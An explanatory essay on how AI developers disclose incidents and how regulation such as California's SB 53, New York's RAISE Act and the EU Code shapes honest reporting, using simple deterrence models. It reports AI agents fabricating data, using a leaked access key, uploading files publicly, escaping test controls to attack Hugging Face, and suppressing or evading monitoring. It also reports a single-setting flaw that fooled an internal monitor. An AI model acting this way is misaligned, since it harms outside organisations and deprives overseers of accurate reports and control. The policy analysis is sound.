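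- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without saying so.
- A model that was answering questions about company earnings found and used a leaked access key. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up.
- Models uploaded data to temporary file-hosting sites so that they could cite it as a source.
- Research models passed messages between training runs through an internal software service.
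- A group of agents had to complete a workbook using only local files. One of them uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link.

Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering several of these incidents, so OpenAI's publishing them is fairly good evidence that it is willing to volunteer some bad news.

OpenAI's disclosures are less impressive for their speed. OpenAI described the six cases as behaviour it had observed in the last six months, but The Indian Express dates one of the file uploads to October 2025, eleven months before publication. The agents with the workbook uploaded their files in April 2026. OpenAI may have found the October case only when it reviewed its records. If so, its description is accurate, but its monitoring was slow.

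The scheme's bigger weakness is how it treats incidents that affect outsiders. The six- and twelve-day targets don't apply to complex cases, which go on a slow track, although OpenAI says it will publish an initial notice as soon as possible. The Hugging Face attack would have gone on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach would have too, and Tom's Hardware gives this as the likely reason OpenAI left it out of the September post. By then, OpenAI had known about the breach for at least five weeks and had emailed the Australian government six days earlier.

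Developers have good reasons to disclose more slowly when an incident involves other people's systems. The victim may need to fix a flaw before attackers hear of it, and may not want publicity. But in these incidents an AI model has done something to the outside world, so regulators have the most reason to want to learn of them quickly. Notifying the authorities confidentially within days would avoid most of the risk of early publication. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

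The scheme is also voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to publish. The company hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. Until it does, a regulator can't tell whether a month with few disclosures means the models behaved well or staff raised the threshold for publication.

### How authorities reacted

Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government and that the way it did so was unacceptable. A taskforce led by his department is reviewing how the government responds to AI-related cyber incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes a separate forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency. The government also wants to know whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australian agencies failed to detect the breach. The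 last question is sensible because a government that detects such breaches itself depends less on the developer's candour.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating the whole industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) says that this investigation followed the Hugging Face attack and warns that such investigations can take years. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role. If so, OpenAI would have faced the investigation even if it had said nothing.

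The European Commission made requests for information. Such requests suit the early stage of an inquiry, when the authority still needs to find out what the developer knows, and they are not accusations.

Fifteen US states joined a coalition in August to demand transparency from OpenAI and have told the company to preserve its records about Hugging Face. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General says in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. But the main model behind the attack was OpenAI's internal research model, so rules for releasing models would not have covered it.

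California, where OpenAI is based, went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the end of that month. He said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that the inquiry had widened from Hugging Face to other incidents and risks involving the company's models. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

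### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company's testing created a public nuisance (a harm to the community at large) and broke a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

The first of the complaint's three claims about disclosure is that Hugging Face was one of at least 80 incidents. The attorney general's office says OpenAI reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those cases. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. They could range from a misplaced file to a break-in at a hospital. OpenAI says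 it has not identified another incident as severe as Hugging Face. The state cites the Medicare breach in reply, but that is a poor counterexample because Australia's ministers called its impact low.

A regulator can see that the public record was thin even without knowing how severe the 80 cases were. If all six cases that OpenAI published in September were among them, they would make up only 7.5%. According to Inc. Russia, the state claims that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, sometimes reaching employees' personal data, and that most of these episodes never became public. If so, OpenAI may have treated the victims properly while leaving everyone else with a misleading picture. It could have published the number of organisations without naming them.

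The second claim, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports it, is Bonta's allegation that OpenAI told the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's own technical report gives him some support, since staff saw such signs in May and June and let the tests continue. The report gives weaker support to his claim, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Staff could foresee that agents would get onto the internet again, because agents had already done so. An attack by hundreds of cooperating agents on another company was a much bigger step, although OpenAI later found that agents had been using other people's Hugging Face credentials as early as May.

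The third claim is that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. The complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, describes OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can brief investigators many times without handing over the documents they requested. A judge who sees the subpoenas and the answers should be able to settle this more easily than the question of what was foreseeable.

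OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it, citing its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards.

The lawsuit may eventually produce better disclosure than the subpoenas did. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence, could provide a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this could happen only if the case isn't settled before trial.

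### Does punishing an admitted incident discourage the next admission?

Much of the case against OpenAI relies on information from the company itself, which supplied the count of more than 80 incidents and published the dates of the missed warnings. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a later report that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at a rival developer might reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

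A simple example shows when this would happen. Suppose an incident brings a penalty of 10 however it comes to light, and outsiders discover 20% of the incidents that a developer hides. Reporting an incident costs 10, while hiding it costs an average of only 2. To make reporting the better choice, the regulator would have to raise the penalty for a hidden incident above 50, because:

0.20 × 50 = 10

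If the regulator reduces the penalty for a reported incident to 4, a penalty above 20 for a hidden one is enough. Better detection has a similar effect. If outsiders discover half of all hidden incidents, a penalty above 20 for a hidden incident is enough even when the penalty for a reported one stays at 10.

The opposing argument is that authorities should punish concealment because doing so encourages candour. In the example, a large enough gap between the two penalties makes honest reporting the better choice for a developer. Parts of California's complaint fit this argument well. If OpenAI made false assurances about its controls or withheld documents from investigators, penalizing that conduct would not increase the penalty for an honest report. Bonta argues that the public still does not know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI was not transparent.

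The complaint's public nuisance claim is about unsafe testing, so it could succeed even if OpenAI had reported every incident within an hour. There is a good case for allowing such claims, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not OpenAI later described it well, and a company that could escape all penalties by filing a report would have less reason to prevent the next attack. A regulator that wants both safety and candour therefore has to penalise the incident itself and add a larger penalty for hiding it.

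The size of the penalty in California's lawsuit depends partly on how the court counts violations. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants and one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted a violation for each person who saw a misleading assurance, the total could be far larger, and most of it would be for deception. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company much more.

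Penalties for concealment also don't cover incidents that a developer never found. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it reviewed its old records. As with the flaws in system cards, punishing a company for what it finds gives it a reason to search less. Searching less seems a more serious danger than outright concealment, since it requires nobody to lie and leaves no incriminating messages. Pusateri's complaint about being singled out therefore has some merit, because a developer that had never counted its own incidents would have had no figure of 80 to give the attorney general.

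There is little evidence yet on whether the lawsuit has made developers more secretive. OpenAI kept publishing unflattering findings after California opened its investigation in September, including the two that Bonta later used. In December, after he had sued, it also described its internal counts of misalignment. But describing how it measures misbehaviour exposes a company to much less liability than admitting that its agents have broken into another organisation. A better test will be whether OpenAI and its rivals disclose the next break-in before the victim does.

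## Can legal duties and penalties make disclosures more honest?

A legal penalty deters a developer from misreporting only if the developer expects to lose more from the penalty than it gains from the misreporting. Let p be the chance that the authorities discover and prove the misreporting, F the penalty and G the gain. Misreporting does not pay when:

p × F > G

Suppose investigators notice one false statement in five and can prove half of those, so a false statement has a 10% chance of being penalized. A penalty of $1 million, the maximum under California's law on AI safety reports, would then deter false statements that gain the developer up to $100,000. The European Union can fine a developer 3% of its turnover. If a company had a turnover of $20 billion, the fine would be $600 million, which would deter false statements that gain it up to $60 million.

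Hiding a bad test result could easily be worth more than $100,000. If it let this company release a model a week earlier, and the model added only 1% to that week's turnover, the company would gain about $3.8 million. A $1 million penalty would not deter the company even if discovery were certain, but the penalty under the 3% rule would deter it even if the chance of discovery were only 1%.

The formula leaves out damage to the company's reputation and lawsuits from victims, either of which could cost more than the fine. It also assumes that courts impose the maximum fine and that governments collect it. There is reason to doubt the second assumption, because the US government has not collected billions of dollars in fines under its law on drug trials.

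### What California requires

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires the incident to involve one of several kinds of behaviour by the model, such as helping to make a biological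 weapon or escaping the developer's control.

A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should make it harder to drop a promise without telling anyone, although the law doesn't expressly require a list of the changes.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban on misleading statements could cover a developer that ran five tests and published only the one it passed, even if every number it published was accurate. But the attorney general would have to learn about the other four tests, and the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

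The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about its model breaks the law without facing this penalty. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments to the bill lowered the maximum from $10 million, added the good-faith exemption and narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

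Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of such an incident leaves out much of what went wrong in 2026. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion in damage, so the fourth category may be the only one that required OpenAI to report it. That category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents did that. The Medicare breach seems even less likely to qualify.

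The reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A company with poor monitoring could take two months to notice an incident, report it two weeks later and still comply.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar to SB 53. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI companies' staff, note that the act requires more detailed safety frameworks than SB 53 and gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report an incident. When New York's governor signed the act in December 2025, her office announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

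Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois law differs most in how the state will check compliance. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the new rules, reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These audits could be much more likely to detect violations than a state attorney general reading company websites.

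The EU AI Act covers more developers than California's law because its safety rules for the most capable models generally start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A Code of Practice describes how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show the European Commission by other means that it complies.

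Signatories must test for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They should give evaluators enough time, computing power and access to test properly. Kodama and Chen cite a recommended minimum of 20 business days with the model. Outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the new model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed.

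Under the Code, developers must report serious disruption to critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10, and other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. They must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reporting in stages suits AI incidents better than a single deadline, because a full investigation can take weeks.

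| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
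| Gain deterred at a 10% chance of detection, for a company with $20 billion in turnover | $100,000 | $100,000, then $300,000 | $60 million |

The EU can impose by far the largest fines, but its rules may not cover every model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion applies to the internal research model behind the Hugging Face attack. California's SB 53 explicitly covers risks from internal use, so its duty is broader in this respect.

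### An agreement without a penalty

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) quotes Trump as calling it "morally binding".

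F in the formula is therefore zero, so a company that misreports faces no fine under the Accord, however likely the auditor is to discover it. The Accord might still have some effect. A company that publicly claims to comply but doesn't could face action for deceiving consumers, and an auditor's findings could help a state prove that a company broke its law. Tam notes that several bills in Congress would make audits and incident reports compulsory, but none has become law.

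### Public reports and confidential ones

These laws require developers to disclose some information to the public and some only to the authorities. In California, developers must publish their safety framework and summaries with each new model. They must send the Office of Emergency Services incident reports and, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These confidential reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must produce an annual summary of incidents that doesn't name the companies.

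The EU relies more on confidential reporting. Under the Code, a developer gives the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model. The developer has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Confidentiality can make developers more forthcoming by reducing the harm they suffer from reporting honestly. In the earlier example, publishing a result harmed a developer as much as a 0.75 increase in its estimated hazard level, and developers at levels 3 and 4 stayed silent. If a confidential report does only as much harm as a 0.25 increase, a level 3 developer faces a total burden of 3.25 if it reports and 3.5 if it doesn't, so it reports. Only level 4 developers stay silent, so the regulator can infer that a silent developer is at level 4.

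When reports are confidential, fewer people can spot mistakes in them. Independent researchers, not officials, found the posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki. A confidential report also doesn't help customers, or other companies whose systems might be vulnerable, unless the authorities pass the warning on. Outsiders can't tell if the regulator ignores a report.

SB 53's rule on redactions is a sensible compromise. A developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from a public document, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. Readers can then tell whether the developer withheld a result or never ran the test, which is usually impossible with a voluntary system card. The developer must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later check whether the stated reason was genuine.

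### The complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. The dispute is about the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May to comply with the law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for the four kinds of risk in the EU Code and assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk. The tier determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply.

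OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. None of their system cards mentioned the tiers or had sections for the four categories. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not cover loss of control. The agents that escaped that summer had made loss of control the most urgent risk.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices met specific legal requirements. On this view, assessing a model under the Preparedness Framework could also satisfy the newer document.

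OpenAI's argument is reasonable for cyberattacks, since it gave Astra its highest rating for that risk and published the evidence. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. If OpenAI assessed that risk under its new framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results. If it didn't, it seems to have broken its own framework, which SB 53 also forbids. OpenAI's best remaining defence would be that another part of its testing counted as the assessment, but it would need to say which part.

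This is still an allegation by a campaign group, not an official finding. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed two months later, relies on other laws, so a ruling in that case might not settle whether the company broke SB 53. If a court accepted the three violations the Midas Project alleges, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Counting each missing tier separately would raise it to $12 million.

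Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* makes the Midas Project's broader argument that such sums deter very little. It puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion and Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes.

Gallagher also describes an earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, and its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for any model with that rating. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Two outside critics concluded the wording was clear. A company that writes its own rules can usually find an ambiguity in them, and no independent body could settle the question before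 the release.

Some people think companies should still write the rules. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who has argued that AI changes too quickly for legislators to set the best standards. This is a good argument against writing technical thresholds into a statute, but it doesn't justify letting companies also judge their own compliance.

### What California proposed in November 2026

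Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as letting developers design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. In practice, the checking is the weaker part. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The complaint about the missing tiers came from a non-profit that read public documents, which can reveal a missing section but not a false number.

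In November 2026, a group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California set baseline standards instead of leaving this to companies, and that independent organisations test models throughout training, development and use. Their other main recommendations would let the state order a shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI systems to design their successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

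CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state would license the auditors and might assign them to companies, so that developers could not choose them. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the auditors would give the authorities unredacted findings.

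Most of these measures would make misreporting easier to detect without raising the fine. If auditors increased the chance of detection from 10% to 60%, a $1 million penalty would deter gains of up to $600,000 instead of $100,000. Even if auditors caught all misreporting, the penalty would not deter gains of more than $1 million.

The shutdown power may also make developers less willing to report honestly, much as penalties for admitted incidents can. At present California cannot order an immediate shutdown, so a developer that reports a serious hazard in confidence has little to fear from the state. If a shutdown would cost the developer $50 million, even with a 50% chance of detection the penalty for hiding the hazard would have to exceed $100 million to make reporting cheaper. A state that learns of an imminent catastrophe should still be able to stop it, so this isn't a reason to reject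 the shutdown power.

The recommendations are not binding. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom had drafted legislation by late November and wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with lawmakers on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

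A developer that must disclose every test result can avoid disclosing a bad one by not running the test. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) shows how a disclosure law can create this problem. In its model, buyers can't tell whether a seller has tested his product. If disclosure is voluntary, they suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result. He can't prove that he never ran a test, so he tests the product and publishes the result.

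If the law requires sellers to disclose any result they have, buyers can believe a seller who says he has none, because hiding one would be illegal. That gives the seller a credible excuse for disclosing nothing, so he may prefer to avoid getting any results.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, argued that a seller who is allowed to hide bad results has more reason to pay for a test, because he can advertise a good result and ignore a bad one. Compulsory disclosure removes this advantage, so sellers test less. Shavell thought this could be an improvement, since sellers might otherwise spend too much on tests. AI developers seem less likely to overspend on tests for hazards, because much of the benefit of finding a hazard goes to people who have no dealings with the developer and don't pay for the test.

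To apply this to an AI developer, suppose releasing a model is worth 100 and the regulator can block a model that fails a test but not an untested one. As in the opening example, 30% of models are hazardous and the test catches 60% of those, so 18% of all models fail. A developer that must disclose its results can expect 82 if it tests and 100 if it doesn't. If disclosure were voluntary, it could test, hide a failure and still release the model. That would be bad for the public, but the developer would at least know about the hazard and might fix it.

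Regulators can solve much of this problem by requiring the test as well as the disclosure. A duty to test is also easier to enforce than a duty to disclose, because a missing test is easier to notice than a hidden result. If regulators always notice a missing test, a penalty just above 18 plus the cost of the test is enough to make the developer run it. Deterring the developer from hiding a failure takes a much larger penalty. Hiding it would gain the developer 100, so with a 10% chance of detection the penalty would have to exceed 1,000.

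The duty must also specify how good the test has to be. A weak test that catches only 20% of hazardous models fails 6% of all models, so it leaves the developer with an expected 94 instead of 82. A developer that only has to run some test will choose the weak one.

SB 53 is vulnerable to this because it mostly requires developers to carry out the tests in their own frameworks. A company that promises fewer tests has fewer results to disclose and fewer promises to break. The EU Code is less vulnerable because it names the risks developers must test for and describes the resources a proper test needs.

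Gallagher argues that SB 53 has already had this effect on Anthropic. The company had endorsed the bill, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's legally binding commitments were therefore vaguer than its voluntary ones.

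This is a plausible example of a duty backfiring, although the Midas Project is a critic of the industry and Anthropic might describe its reasons differently. The law may still cover the voluntary policy to some extent, because it bans false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. OpenAI also has two documents, but its legal framework promised to assess loss of control, which the older document did not. The law therefore seems to have led OpenAI to make an extra promise, even if the company didn't keep it.

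Thresholds can also pressure developers to understate their systems' capabilities. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky has said that the company's original policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

xAI's record is more suspicious. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, explaining that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The score could be a coincidence, but developers that adjust a model until it just passes would produce many scores like it.

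### When the developer sincerely disagrees about the danger

An over-optimistic developer can do as much harm as a dishonest one, but penalties for false statements can't correct a developer that believes its own reassuring report. SB 53's good-faith exemption protects such a developer if its belief was reasonable, and punishing honest mistakes would make companies afraid to publish any estimate.

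Economists usually recommend charging developers for the harm they cause, so that they take it into account. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows that this works poorly when the regulator can't observe what developers believe. In the paper's model, developers are more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm their AI might do to others.

Suppose a release brings benefits of 100, all of which go to the developer, and might cause harm of 1,000. Society puts the probability of harm at 15%, so it expects a harm of 150 and would prefer that the developer not release the model. The developer puts the probability at 5%. If it must pay for any harm afterwards, it expects to pay only 50, so it releases the model.

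Charging this developer three times the harm would stop it from releasing its model, because it would then expect to pay 150. But the regulator doesn't know which developers are optimistic. Suppose another developer has a safer model and agrees with society that the probability of harm is 8%. Society expects a harm of 80 from this model and wants it released, but under a triple charge the developer would expect to pay 240 and hold it back.

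The regulator could instead charge a fee in advance based on its own estimate of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such a fee can lead to the right decision about full release but may also lead developers to run trials that are too large. An optimistic developer overvalues the trial because it expects the results to persuade society to share its optimism.

The proposed solution is to regulate in two stages. The regulator first either approves the AI model immediately or requires a limited trial, whose size it sets. It then uses the trial results to decide whether to permit full release or withdraw the AI model. In the theoretical model, this gives the best outcome for society without the regulator needing to know what the developer believes. Financial regulators already do something similar with "sandboxes", which let firms try a new product on a small group of customers. Britain's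 regulator set one up in 2015, and more than 50 others have followed.

Staged testing has two weaknesses when applied to the most capable AI models. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a successful trial produces information that everyone can see. A real developer could run its own trial and report the results selectively, so the regulator would need to run the trial or see the full records. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that a small trial does little harm and that the regulator can reverse it. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice to a thousand people, but much less reasonable for agents that can break out of a test, as OpenAI's did. For such models, the regulator would need to approve the test conditions as well as the release.

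### Which rules can screen out bad providers

Ideally, a regulator's rules would lead developers of safe models to apply for permission and developers of unsafe ones not to. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is possible. It assumes that the regulator sees only a model's outputs on a limited number of test questions, while the developer knows how well the model performs.

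The basic method resembles Spence's costly signal. Suppose a provider pays 10 to take a test and receives a licence worth 15 if it passes. An unsafe provider with a 60% chance of passing expects to get back 9, so it does not apply. A safe provider with an 80% chance expects 12, so it applies. The regulator does not have to detect every unsafe provider, because unsafe providers have no financial reason to apply.

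Singh and colleagues (not the group that studied Chatbot Arena) prove that such a scheme can separate providers perfectly only if the set of test behaviours that break the rule is convex and closed. Convex means that any random mixture of two rule-breaking behaviours also breaks the rule. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a provider exactly on that boundary counts as failing.

A checklist usually doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a rule requires a service to block more than 75% of dangerous requests about hacking and more than 75% of those about biology. One model blocks 100% of the hacking requests and 60% of the biology ones, and another does the reverse. Both break the rule. But a provider that sends each request to one of the two models at random blocks 80% of both kinds and passes, without improving either model. An attacker could then repeat a request until it reached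 the model that was weak on that subject.

The regulator could tighten the rule so that no such mixture passes, but it would then reject some good providers. In this example, the two percentages would have to add up to more than 175, so a single model that blocked 90% of both kinds of request would pass. A single model that blocked 80% of both would fail, although it met the original standard, because its results would look the same as the mixture's.

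SB 53 and the EU Code both list several separate hazards, and a developer that is dangerous on any one of them should fail. A rule based on the average across hazards would meet the mathematical condition, but it could pass a developer with a serious weakness in one area.

Singh and colleagues tested their theory on rules about fairness and about models that rely on misleading patterns in data, not on catastrophic hazards. They also assume that providers are rational and that the regulator can't look inside the service. If an inspector could see how the service chooses between models, the regulator could test each model separately, and the mixture would fail.

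## What do outside evaluators and employees add?

An inspector who can see inside a company gives the regulator a second source of information about a model's hazards. This helps only if the inspector is free to contradict the developer, which depends on whether the developer controls the inspector's access, choice of tests and publications.

In the opening example, 82 of 100 models passed the developer's own test, and 12 of those were hazardous, so a model that passed had about a 0.15 probability of being hazardous. An outside evaluator with good access and its own choice of tests might catch 60% of those 12. If it also publishes whatever it finds, a clean report lowers the probability to 4.8/74.8, or about 0.06.

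An evaluator with poor access might catch only 20% of the 12, so a clean report would leave the probability at 0.12. If the developer picks the evaluator's tests and they have the same gaps as its own, the evaluator catches nothing new and the probability stays at 0.15. It also stays at 0.15 if the developer deletes the hazards the evaluator finds from the report, because all 82 reports then look clean.

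Blocking a whole report conceals less than editing it, as long as the regulator knows that the assessment took place. Suppose developers block every bad report, and one in ten clean reports also goes unpublished, perhaps because of a dispute over trade secrets. About 14.7 of the 82 models would then have no report, and 7.7 of those would be hazardous, so a missing report would raise the probability of a hazard to about 0.52.

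### Four kinds of outside check

In outside testing so far, a developer has mostly invited a specialist organisation to try out a model shortly before release. The testers usually work through an API, a connection that lets them send the model prompts and read its answers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. OpenAI acknowledges that tests using a standard harness, the software that gives a model its tools, can understate what the model can do.

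Even an excellent test of the finished model comes too late to catch some hazards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

The UK AI Security Institute is more independent because the government funds it and it designs its own tests. But it depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and its study of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models showed that this access varies. Anthropic also chose the headline for the institute's finding about Mythos 5 in the model's system card.

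Brundage and colleagues propose something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models in internal use, computing records and how managers make safety decisions. The proposal has four levels of assurance. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so a regulator reading any audit available today still has to trust the developer to some extent. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits. But the paper also calls for a body to audit the auditors.

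In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that monitors were much less likely to check it. METR said this flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

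| | What outsiders can examine | Who chooses the tests | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-release testing | Usually a nearly finished model, through an API | Evaluator, within a scope the developer agrees | Often the developer, through the contract |
| UK AI Security Institute | Varies by company | The institute | The institute for its own studies, the developer for its system card |
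| Full audit, as proposed | Models, training, computing, records and staff | Auditor, against set standards | Full report to the board and perhaps regulators, shorter version for the public |
| Embedded assessment, as proposed | Whatever an employee doing similar work could see | Evaluator, who can follow up surprises | Evaluator, with narrow redactions by the developer |

Charnock and colleagues list four options for publishing the findings of an embedded assessment: nothing at all, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Even the bare statement is useful, because a regulator can be suspicious of a missing report only if it knows there was an assessment. A summary gives the regulator the conclusion, but only a detailed report lets it judge how likely the evaluators were to find a hazard.

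They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. They also suggest an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before publication. That might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company block an unfavourable report, so the regulator should insist on being told when an assessment starts.

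### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

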